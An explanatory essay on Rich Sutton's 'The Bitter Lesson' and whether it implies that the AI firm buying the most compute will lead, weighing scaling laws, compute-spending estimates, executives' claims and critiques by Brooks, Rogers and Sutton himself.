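# What the bitter lesson implies about which AI firms lead

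## What Sutton's essay says, and the question it raises about firms

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge of the problem in the long run. The computer scientist Rich Sutton made this claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay of about a thousand words that he posted on his website on 13 March of that year. Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves by trial, error and reward. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for that work, as The Next Web reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). Sutton, who doubts that ever larger language models are the way to achieve intelligence, announced his own company, Oak Lab, in July 2026.

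Many researchers accept the claim, including some whose proposals seem to contradict it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues for AI systems that specialise, yet endorses the lesson outright. Sutton was advising researchers on where to put their effort. But the largest AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on computation, and some readers have taken the essay as a guide to which of those companies will win.

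### The claim and the reason for it

Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and by a wide margin. A general method, such as search or learning, is not tailored to one problem and improves with more computation. The alternative is to write domain knowledge into the system, meaning what people know about a particular problem, such as chess strategy or phonetics.

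Sutton's reason is that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. This generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A researcher who treats computing power as fixed has few ways to improve a system except to add knowledge. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't. Sutton grants that a team could in principle both add knowledge and pursue methods that use more computation. In practice, time spent on one is time not spent on the other, people grow attached to their choice, and the added knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

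The cost of computation is still falling. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It barely grew until the middle of 2024, then jumped as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost at its launch in 2016, after inflation, but performs roughly 200 times as much calculation, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much.

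### Four cases

Sutton supports the claim with history, starting with chess. A search program looks ahead through sequences of possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and picks the move with the best outcome if the opponent replies well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov this way in 1997. Most computer-chess researchers had worked on methods that used human understanding of the game, and Sutton remembers them as poor losers who complained that brute force was not how people played.

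In his notes on the essay, the scientist Michael Nielsen agrees that search was central to Deep Blue's chess play, but he calls the machine a hybrid because it also relied on human knowledge. At its peak, it evaluated about 200 million positions a second on custom chips. It scored those positions using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert chess knowledge. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own side's pawn, if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's builders thought this feature was critical in the second game of the match. AlphaZero, developed two decades later by the AI laboratory DeepMind, is a purer example of Sutton's lesson because it started with only the rules and learned chess by playing against itself.

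The same thing happened in Go about 20 years after chess. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or special features of the game, and Sutton judges that all of this effort was irrelevant or worse. Learning mattered more in Go than it had for Deep Blue. The programs played against themselves and learned a value function, which estimates how good a position is for the player.

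The third case is speech recognition. In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US military, sponsored a competition in which some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate from data how likely each state is to follow another. The entrants using these models did much more computation and won. Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on very large sets of examples, later used even more computation and less built-in knowledge.

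Sutton's last example is computer vision. Early researchers treated seeing as a search for edges, simple solid shapes, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of distinctive points in an image. Neural networks have replaced all these methods. They keep a little built-in structure, chiefly convolution, which applies the same small filter at every place in the image.

Sutton draws a four-step pattern from these histories. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. A breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which is to scale up computation through search and learning. The lesson is bitter because researchers preferred the approach that lost.

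Sutton writes that search and learning are the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily". With more computation, a search can examine more possibilities before a decision, and a learning system can be adjusted more times, on more examples. Neither requires a person to understand the problem in more detail first. Sutton argues that because the world is endlessly complex, researchers should build in only "meta-methods", procedures that can discover that complexity.

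Sutton gives no timetable. Nielsen asks whether "ultimately" means 5 years, 20 or 100. He guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. This vagueness matters more for firms than for the field as a whole, because a company selling access to its models has to care about the next year or two.

### Compute, and what firms use it for

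People in the industry call this resource compute, meaning the calculation available for training, testing or running AI models. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Nvidia's H800 chip can perform at most just under 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so one chip would need more than 3,000 years to complete such a run.

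Developers train a model by showing it examples and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most compute and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics. Running the finished model for users also takes compute, because each answer requires a new calculation. Engineers call this inference, and it has used more compute since developers began training models to work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

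Outsiders tend to forget that AI companies also use compute for experiments. Before committing to a large run, researchers try out ideas in smaller ones, most of which never become a product. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest covered experiments, the generation of artificial training data, basic research and other development work. The split was similar at two much smaller Chinese companies, with final runs taking about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, though these estimates have wide error bars. Companies also need compute to serve users. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of Anthropic's finances that the company spent about $4.1 billion on compute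 for research and training in 2025, and $2.7 billion on inference.

"The firm with the most compute" is therefore ambiguous, because a firm can own many chips and still have less compute for experiments than a rival that owns very few. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the five developers with the most compute available in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Google owns a great deal, but it rents much of that to other firms or uses it elsewhere in the business, so its own AI laboratory can't use it.

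The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date, and a firm leads when the best of them is its own. Most arguments about firms use a scaling law to connect compute to the frontier. Researchers train a series of models with more and more compute, measure how many errors each one makes, and fit a formula to the results. The error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but each further cut of the same proportion requires multiplying the compute again. Sutton said only that more computation wins in the end, whereas researchers can use a scaling law to estimate how much better a model should get for a given increase in compute.

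According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Each dollar therefore bought about 1.4 times as much compute as it had the year before. Most of the growth came from bigger budgets rather than from the falling cost of compute, on which Sutton built his argument. This matters for which firms lead, because a firm's competitors can eventually buy the same cheaper chips but can't draw on its budget. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

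### From research methods to companies

Sutton's essay compares research methods over decades. It doesn't discuss budgets or market position, and it names no AI firm, not even IBM in the passage on chess. In each of his cases, one side relies more on domain knowledge and the other more on computation, while computation gets cheaper for both. He doesn't compare teams that use the same general method with unequal compute, or teams that have equal compute but use different general methods. Someone ranking today's leading developers, which all train large neural networks, would want those comparisons.

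Sutton writes that the knowledge speech researchers had built into their systems proved a waste of their time once far more computing power was available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Cheaper chips provide the computing power, but somebody has to find the means to use it well, and Sutton doesn't discuss who does that or how hard it is. In his account of Go, too, the older work lost its value only "once search was applied effectively at scale".

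Others soon applied the argument to companies. Nielsen quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen on OpenAI, which had fewer staff than DeepMind and no parent company like Google to fund it. In Branwen's account, OpenAI bet that simple algorithms would become powerful if it made them large enough, and it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money. By 2025 writers were also applying the argument to individual models. In *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, the mathematician John Cook (2025) says he came to Sutton's essay through Alberto Romero's article "Grok 3: Another Win For The Bitter Lesson", which refers to a model made by Elon Musk's firm xAI.

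The question, then, is whether the bitter lesson implies that the firm with the most compute will have the best models.

On the compute reading, firms will be separated by how much compute they can use, because general methods win, they improve with compute, and the leading developers all know the main ones. The economist Joy Buchanan (2026) concludes in *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* that if scaling is the way to get more intelligence, more hardware should keep producing better AI systems. The compute reading applies the same reasoning to individual firms.

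On the researcher reading, the lesson describes the kind of method a firm should look for, but people still have to discover which methods scale and make them work at a size nobody has tried, so leadership depends on who does that well. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient machine learning, traces a popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need" to Sutton's essay. It argues that scale is necessary but cannot by itself explain recent progress or show where to go next.

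## The argument that the largest buyer of compute will lead

People who apply the bitter lesson to firms include a newsletter writer, an investor and the heads of companies that buy the compute. They don't all mean the same thing by winning, and most don't explain how they get from Sutton's claim to their own.

### Grok 3 and DeepSeek

In *Grok 3*, a February 2025 article in The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto Romero called xAI's new model perhaps the clearest victory so far for the bitter lesson. He wrote that Grok 3 matched the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and beat them in some areas, even though xAI had entered the field later. xAI had trained it at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Romero didn't know whether xAI had changed the model's design, or how much its engineers had done to make training efficient. He guessed that they had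 relied mostly on using more compute than even OpenAI could.

He also gives a general reason for a firm to put compute first. Anyone with money can usually buy more of it, whereas a better algorithm takes a rare insight that may not work at a larger scale.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had built a model about as good as OpenAI's o1 with roughly 50,000 Nvidia chips, half as many as xAI had. Sceptics took this as evidence that ingenuity matters more than giant clusters. Romero considers DeepSeek an exception that still supports the case for scale. He argues that its engineers optimised everything they could because they had no alternative, and that they would have got much better results with 100,000 chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had acknowledged that US export controls were the main obstacle to better models.

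A shortage of compute did hold DeepSeek back. But Romero also concedes that the lesson "very much praises" better algorithms, and if so, DeepSeek was never an exception to it. The researchers who lose in Sutton's account are those who write domain knowledge into a system. Optimising the code that runs on a chip lets a general method run with less compute, without adding any knowledge of chess or phonetics to the model. DeepSeek is an exception only to the claim that the firm with more chips will have the better model, which Sutton never made.

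Grok 3 is weaker evidence for that claim than Romero suggests. If xAI really used more compute than OpenAI could, it still only joined the leaders, which is good evidence that compute helps a latecomer catch up. Romero thought xAI was better placed than DeepSeek for the next round, and arguably better placed than OpenAI and Anthropic, but wouldn't say who would be ahead in a year. Semafor's *Elon Musk is winning the AI race* (2024) had been less careful, citing how quickly xAI built its computing cluster. By February 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, judged that xAI had hoped to pull ahead with extra compute and had failed.

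### Why investors like the lesson

Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, argues in *Bitter Economics* (2025) that the direct consequence of the bitter lesson is "systems that turn large amounts of capital into working solutions". Large software projects used to become so complicated that extra money and programmers often slowed them down, and Casado writes that too much funding usually harms a young company. In AI, however, he argues that a fairly small team can spend a great deal on data and chips and get a more powerful system for it. A technical problem then becomes an economic question of whether there is enough data and compute to solve it and whether the solution will earn back its cost.

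Sutton's lesson may be unwelcome to researchers, but Casado thinks it is good for investors, at least until the industry hits "the next wall of complexity". As an investor, he has a reason to like this conclusion, though it may still be right. His claim is about the whole industry, and he doesn't try to say which frontier firm will lead. If any talented team that can raise capital can turn it into capability, several firms can do so at once.

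Inverted Passion's *Why frontier labs are scaling-pilled* argues that whatever compute a firm has, a competitor with more can use it to solve a wider range of problems, and solve them better. Human insight also requires computation, according to the essay, but that computation happens in brains, and the world has only about eight billion of them. Brains are also hard to coordinate, whereas factories can keep making chips. On this view, investors pay for scale because the alternative is to wait for an Einstein to discover a better algorithm, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

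This plausibly explains why people invest in compute, but it is a poor reason to expect the largest spender to win. If every well-funded firm takes the predictable path, an unpredictable discovery is one of the few things left that could put one firm ahead of the others.

### What the heads of AI firms say

Elon Musk came closest to stating the whole argument in a February 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Musk said that ideas move between AI companies along with the people who have them, and that the companies are rarely more than about six months apart. They then hit a limit on hardware, he said, and "whichever company can scale hardware the fastest will be the leader". He expected that to be xAI. Musk didn't mention the bitter lesson here, and his measure is a little different from money spent. He expected electricity to be the main constraint within a year and chips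 within three to four years, so the winner would be the firm that could switch on the most chips soonest.

OpenAI made a version of this argument to investors in April 2026, in a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI put its capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, up from 0.6 the year before, and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. (Companies often measure data centres by the electrical power they can draw.) OpenAI expected Anthropic to reach 7 or 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and was planning 30 for itself by 2030. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) adds that OpenAI sent the memo after Anthropic announced a more powerful model, Mythos.

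The memo's reasoning is mostly about customers. OpenAI called compute "a product constraint" and argued that a firm short of it would struggle to serve its users and improve its products. These problems could well decide which firm earns more, but a firm can have the best model and still have too few chips to serve everyone. Kim makes this complaint about Anthropic's Claude, which often went down under heavy demand.

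OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more careful, conditional claim that June. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reports his suggestion that the firm with the most compute will eventually win if models keep improving fast and the leading firms improve at roughly the same pace. His supporting figures were again about demand. He said that perhaps 10 or 20 million people were using AI agents, compared with about a billion ChatGPT users, and that the world would not have enough compute for all of them.

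Anthropic's leaders accept much of the premise and draw a different conclusion. In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026, the company's chief executive describes a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and calls its idea "basically the same" as Sutton's. Clever techniques don't matter very much, Amodei holds, and only a few things do. He recalls listing seven:

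- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a training objective that can keep scaling
- two technical conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable

Compute comes first, but a firm could have the most of it and still choose narrow data or a poor objective.

His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, used the company's record as a counterexample. PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Criticizes Overspending by Rivals* quotes her claim from January 2026 that Anthropic had had the most powerful models for most of the past several years, despite always having "a fraction" of its competitors' compute and capital. All these speakers had a commercial interest in what they said, since Musk and Brockman were raising or spending enormous sums on hardware and Anthropic had less of it. Their statements are better evidence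 of what the firms believe, or want investors to believe, than of who will lead.

### The argument in five premises

Put together from these versions, the argument runs as follows:

1. General methods that exploit compute beat methods built on domain knowledge.
2. All the firms at the frontier use such general methods.
3. Their methods are close to equal.
4. More compute spent on an equal method gives a better model.
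5. Compute goes to whoever pays most for it.

So the largest buyer of compute will have the best models.

Nobody quoted above states all five. Musk comes closest with his remarks on ideas and hardware, while Casado covers the first and something like the fourth. To be charitable, the conclusion should also be narrowed slightly, to the firm that buys the most compute and uses it to develop models, because a firm can own many chips and use few of them for that. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet it isn't clear that Google DeepMind had more compute available than OpenAI did.

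Sutton's history supports the first premise and none of the others. It can't carry the conclusion alone, for three reasons.

Sutton calls general methods the most effective in his opening sentence but, as Cook noticed, doesn't say there "compared to what". He is comparing them with methods built on domain knowledge, not with the same methods run on fewer chips. A person could therefore accept everything Sutton wrote about chess and speech and have no view on which firm will lead.

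**Cheaper compute and a larger share.** The falling cost of computation, Sutton's reason for the lesson, helps every buyer. A little algebra shows how completely it drops out of a comparison between firms. Take a simple scaling law, E = kC⁻ᵃ, in which E is the part of a model's error that training can remove, C is the effective compute, and k and a are constants fitted to experiments. Effective compute is the compute a firm buys times its compute multiplier m, the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed for the same result. If the firm spends a budget B at a price p per unit, then C = mB/p. For two firms that pay the same price, the ratio of their errors is

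E₁/E₂ = (m₁B₁ / m₂B₂)⁻ᵃ

The price has vanished. If chips become ten times cheaper, both models improve and the ratio stays where it was. What remains is the ratio of budgets, which the compute reading emphasises, and the ratio of multipliers, which it assumes to be close to one. (The formula treats a better method as a constant saving. If one firm's method also improved faster with scale, its a would differ as well, and the gap would change as both firms grew.)

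Sutton's argument would still work if no company's budget had grown at all. The argument about firms depends on budgets from the start.

Sutton's claim is about the long run and has no timetable, whereas a firm leads at a particular date, with the models it has then. The largest buyer can change in the meantime, and buying the most compute also risks bankruptcy. Amodei told Patel that firms must commit to data centres a year or two before they know what their revenue will be. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute for the end of 2027 and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Patel replied that a larger purchase is worth making if a competitor is making one. Amodei agreed that this could bring some gain but thought the risk of ruin outweighed it.

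### What would make each premise false

All five premises are empirical, including Sutton's. He presents the lesson as a set of historical observations, and a system that relied on domain knowledge and stayed ahead of general methods as compute grew would count against it. No well-known system in chess or speech recognition has done this. But Sutton doesn't say how long general methods should take to catch up, so a defender can always say they need more time.

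All frontier firms train large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, which supports the premise that they use general methods. The strongest objection to that premise may come from Sutton himself. Patel, who had interviewed Sutton, put a version of the objection to Amodei, though he wasn't sure Sutton would phrase it the same way. He suggested that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute, or purpose-made training exercises to learn how to use Excel. If the objection is right, the leading firms are all scaling the wrong thing. The largest buyer of compute might still lead that group for a while, but an outsider with a better learning method could overtake them all.

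The argument assumes that the firms' methods are close to equal. The direct test would be to give two firms the same compute and data and compare the models they train. A large difference would make the premise false. Outsiders can't run this test because the firms keep their training methods secret, so people argue from how similar the finished models are. That is weak evidence, because two models can be equally good either when the firms have equal methods and equal compute or when one firm has made up for less compute with a better method. Musk's figure of six months, even if it is right, is not obviously small. By Romero's account, OpenAI went from o1 to its successor, o3, in three months, so a firm six months behind in methods could be two models behind.

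Scaling laws support the claim that more compute on an equal method gives a better model, but it is uncertain how much better. If a in the formula above were 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling a firm's compute would lower the removable error by about 3.4%. A small fall in error can bring a noticeable gain in ability, so the doubling can still be worthwhile, but a modest advantage in compute may be hard to see in the finished model. Amodei makes the same point with a made-up firm that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. Raising training's share to 70% would give the firm 1.4 times as much training compute, but he thinks the extra $20 billion might do more good in serving customers or "hiring engineers who are kind of better at what they're doing". The claim would be false if more compute stopped helping, for instance because a firm had run out of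 useful data.

The last premise, that compute goes to whoever pays most, is not entirely true, because sellers and governments have to some extent decided who can buy. Export controls kept DeepSeek from freely buying the chips it wanted, whatever it was willing to pay. Romero thought Nvidia was favouring xAI with priority access to its next chips. Musk's worry about electricity is another reason to doubt the premise, since a firm that has paid for its chips may still have to wait for the power to run them.

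American firms with enough money, though, have usually been able to get compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers together had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a firm with the funds could still take over capacity from other users. In 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, the data centre that Romero had seen as xAI's great advantage. Colossus 1 then had computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s.

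### The repaired argument

A defender of the compute reading can argue from the fact that everyone has learned Sutton's lesson, without claiming that the lesson itself implies anything about firms. In Sutton's stories, one side relied on domain knowledge and the other on computation, and that difference decided the outcome. Frontier firms no longer differ in this way. If they also hire from the same pool of people and learn of each other's ideas within months, they will have much the same methods, so the multipliers in the formula cancel and only their compute budgets differ. This is Brockman's claim, including its "if" condition.

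This argument is much better than the original, and it doesn't assume that research is unimportant. Research might produce nearly all of the field's progress without giving any firm a lasting lead, provided that each discovery soon reaches all of them. Inverted Passion adds that the firm with more compute might also do better research, because it can use the extra compute to search for better algorithms, which then help it get more out of all its compute.

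But the methods needn't be very different to change the result. OpenAI and Anthropic are a useful example because the gap in their compute is fairly well documented. According to the capacity figures in OpenAI's memo, OpenAI had about 1.4 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much on compute as OpenAI that year, which makes the ratio about 2.4. If both firms had devoted the same share of their compute to developing models, Anthropic could have cancelled OpenAI's whole advantage with methods that needed somewhere between 40% and 75% as much compute for the same result. So the repaired argument needs more than roughly equal methods. It needs the differences in method to be smaller than the differences in compute, which are not enormous among the top few firms. The argument is far stronger when the largest buyer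 is compared with a firm that has a hundredth of its compute.

The repair also doesn't explain how the firms got their shared methods. A researcher who knows the bitter lesson has reason to prefer search and learning to hand-written knowledge, but still has to decide which kind of learning to scale next, on what data, and towards what objective. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of literary text, and it did not generalise well to other kinds. Amodei told Patel that models began to generalise only once researchers trained them on a broad sample of the internet, as OpenAI did for GPT-2. Both models came from a general method that could absorb more compute, but researchers had to work out that the first one lacked breadth of data.

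Romero runs into the same difficulty. He writes that a firm that finds a wall should change the thing it scales and keep scaling, but the firm must then work out what to scale instead. He says the companies had found that larger models were bringing smaller gains, and OpenAI then showed with o1 that it could get further by letting a model use more compute to think before answering. Earlier, he notes, no one had known whether something like ChatGPT would work as well as it did. Brockman, a firm believer in compute, describes the work in similar terms in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026). He says that when a model fails to scale as expected, the cause is a mistake in the mathematics or the code, and finding it takes people who understand every layer of the system.

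A fair answer to this, on the compute reading, is that a discovery also helps the discoverer's rivals. DeepSeek and xAI were both building new models when OpenAI changed direction. Romero thinks the change helped them catch up, because the new kind of training was still cheap and OpenAI's years of experience with ever larger models mattered less. OpenAI found the next thing to scale and kept what Romero called a moderate advantage. He expected the new training to become as expensive as the old, at which point only firms with enough money and compute would stay competitive.

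## Which kinds of human knowledge the lesson counts against

OpenAI's researchers needed ingenuity to discover that a model does better when it can spend more compute on thinking. Whether their success fits the bitter lesson depends on which kinds of ingenuity Sutton meant to discourage. People put at least four kinds into an AI system:

- domain knowledge, such as when a rook is well placed
- knowledge of methods, which is what they know about searching and learning, whatever the problem
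- engineering skill, which makes a method run quickly and reliably on many chips
- knowledge in the training data, which other people wrote down, labelled or demonstrated before a model learned from it

Sutton argues that it is a mistake to rely on "human knowledge of the domain". The losing side in each of his four cases did so, using concepts such as phonemes, edges and principles of good chess. He also tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, symmetries or other agents.

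Sutton would replace that knowledge with knowledge of methods. The meta-methods he recommends have to find good approximations to the world, and he says the search for these should be "by our methods, not by us". People still have to invent the methods, and Sutton, who invented several of the main techniques of reinforcement learning, is unlikely to think such work unimportant. In 2026 he said in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that "you need fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation.

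Sutton writes little about engineering in the essay, but what he writes sounds favourable. He credits the winning chess program's success to search "with special hardware and software" and never suggests that its builders should have waited for ordinary computers to become fast enough.

Sutton is least clear about training data. He praises speech recognition systems that learned from "huge training sets" of recordings that people had to transcribe. But he ends by asking for agents that discover things as people do, not ones that "contain what we have discovered". A model trained on much of the internet contains many of those discoveries. Most of the later argument about language models comes from this ambiguity.

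The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) reports in *Animals vs Ghosts* that researchers at the leading labs already ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it automatically benefits from added computation. They treat the answer as a sign of whether the idea is worth pursuing, which helps only if they already have ideas to choose from.

### Brooks's reply

Six days after Sutton posted his essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that deep learning had moved the need for human ingenuity elsewhere without reducing it. His first example was convolution, which people designed into vision networks because an object can appear anywhere in an image. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude.

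His next example was a vision network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He wrote that no person would make this error, because people know that stop signs are red. People also have colour constancy, the ability to recognise a colour in different light, which the network lacked. Its developers could try to fix this with more training images, but people would have to collect and label them. People also had to choose the network's design, training regime and, increasingly, chips. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that such a system manages without human knowledge. He concluded that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including all this human work.

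Sutton can accept most of this. His essay is about where to direct human ingenuity, though Brooks argues as if Sutton wanted to minimise it. Someone who designs a learning procedure that works for both images and speech has followed Sutton's advice. Shifting ingenuity from hand-written descriptions of objects to network design is roughly what he recommended.

The point about labels is harder to answer. A label that marks a picture as a stop sign records something a person knows about the domain, and a million labels record a lot of it. Brooks also noticed in 2019 that only very large companies could afford the compute to train many of the networks then in use. That observation has held up well, and the compute reading starts from it. His point about Moore's law has held up less well. He cited computer architects who thought the doubling time for computation on a chip was stretching from one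 year to twenty, but Epoch AI's figures show that computation is still getting cheaper quickly.

### Convolution and the Transformer

Convolution is awkward for Sutton's argument because it contains some domain knowledge. It assumes that an object looks the same wherever it appears, which is a symmetry of space, and Sutton lists both space and symmetries among the things researchers shouldn't build in. Yet he accepts convolution. He says that modern vision networks use "only" convolution and certain kinds of invariance, which suggests he sees these as a small remnant of built-in knowledge.

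The best defence of built-in knowledge is that its harm depends on what it rules out. A commenter under Brooks's post suggested encoding knowledge that excludes incorrect solutions without excluding correct ones. Convolution comes close to this, but a rule that every chair has four legs fails because it excludes chairs that don't.

Even convolution was partly dispensable. In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and has much less built-in knowledge of space. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but matched or beat them after training on hundreds of millions. As Sutton would expect, the built-in assumption helped while data and compute were limited, but with more of both the network could learn what it needed.

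The Vision Transformer adapts the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Google researchers published the original in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. For each word, the network calculates which other words in the passage matter most and draws on those. The design includes no grammar and no dictionary of meanings, and developers have since used it for images, sound and protein sequences.

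That suggests we can roughly tell the two kinds of knowledge apart by asking whether an idea would still help if the problem changed. The Transformer easily passes this test. Convolution passes for images and sound but is less useful elsewhere, and a rule about rooks fails because it only applies to chess. The people who invented the Transformer were extremely clever, and the bitter lesson doesn't count against them.

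### Knowledge that comes in through the data

Brooks's point about labels applies more strongly to large language models (LLMs), which learn mostly from human writing. Anna Rogers discusses it in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. She distinguishes two readings of Sutton. The soft reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computation. The hard reading is that scale is all you need.

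Rogers doubts that many language researchers are seriously committed to the hard reading, and Sutton's essay supports only the soft one. But people who expect the largest buyer of compute to win must rely on something close to the hard reading. Under the soft reading, a firm could also win by finding a better way to use computation.

Rogers then asks whose knowledge the soft reading is about. Sutton meant the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, not that of the people who wrote the text it learns from. A chess or Go program can generate as many games as it needs, select what to practise, and get information of uniform quality from every game. But text exists only because somebody wrote it, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. She concludes that scaling made language models more dependent on human knowledge.

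Rogers argues that artificial text doesn't remove the dependence on people, because the model that writes it learned from them. In the slides for her talk, she grants that generated examples can teach a model the form of a summary, but says they can't supply the facts in it. This is convincing for facts that nobody can work out, such as who owns a particular shop. It is less convincing in mathematics, where a model can generate a proof that no person has written and a program can check it. Rogers allows for this exception, since she says the dependence is unavoidable where human knowledge is a big part of what a system has to model, and contrasts this with physics and abstract logic.

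Developers also have to decide how much code, mathematics, fiction and ordinary web text to include in the training data. They often run data ablations, training trial models on different mixtures and keeping the mixture whose model scores best on benchmarks they picked beforehand. Rogers compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, with each rule now replaced by hundreds of examples.

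Her comparison is about half right. Developers who choose data to suit a particular test are indirectly using domain knowledge, because they rely on what they know about that test. But trying many data mixtures and keeping the best is also a search, and a firm with more compute can try more of them. People still decide what to measure, so a firm gains an advantage by choosing measures that predict how useful the model will be.

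Rogers also notes that OpenAI had exclusive access to data from FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, when it reported its results. She takes this as a sign that knowledge of a specific task still helps. The evidence is weak, because she doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, and she notes that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better later without privileged access.

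### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Language models also learn from practice. A model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. In mathematics this resembles AlphaZero's self-play, because people supply the rules and a way to mark answers but don't have to know the solution. Unlike AlphaZero, the model usually starts with what it learned from human text.

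In office work, people have to supply much more. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes companies that build practice environments for the AI labs, for instance to teach a model to navigate a web browser. Patel later raised such purpose-made exercises with Amodei.

Investors are still funding the business. Plato, a San Francisco company, raised $16 million to build simulated workplaces where agents learn jobs (Ana-Maria Stanciuc, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, took part in the round.

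How close the same learning algorithm comes to Sutton's ideal therefore depends on how much someone must know about a job to write and mark the exercises. Rogers cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for the view that this kind of training now takes more knowledge engineering than pre-training does. If so, a firm that wants to improve its models in accounting or law needs people who understand those fields, in addition to chips. It can hire them or pay a company like Plato, but more compute won't replace them.

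### Sutton's case against language models

Many people have cited the bitter lesson to justify scaling up language models. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Sutton said it was "an interesting question" whether these models are a case of it. He said they clearly use massive computation, but "they're also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected them to run short of human data and lose to systems that learn from experience, which could perform better and scale further. If they did, language models would become a new example of the bitter lesson, as the method that relied on human knowledge and lost.

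Sutton uses "experience" to mean that a system acts, sees what happens, receives a reward and adjusts. A language model in pre-training learns what a person would say next. Sutton argued that this gives it no goal, and that without a goal nothing it says can be right or wrong. It also stops learning once people start using it. An employee becomes useful by getting to know particular clients and colleagues, and Sutton doesn't think anyone could put all of that knowledge into a model in advance.

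Patel asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point, with learning from experience added afterwards. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice, starting with human knowledge and then moving to a scalable method had always turned out badly. He thought that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach, though he admitted that he was speculating.

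The Go programs only partly fit Sutton's account. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself. As Sutton pointed out, AlphaZero learned without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo. But AlphaGo was already better than any human player, so starting with human knowledge had not stopped it from succeeding.

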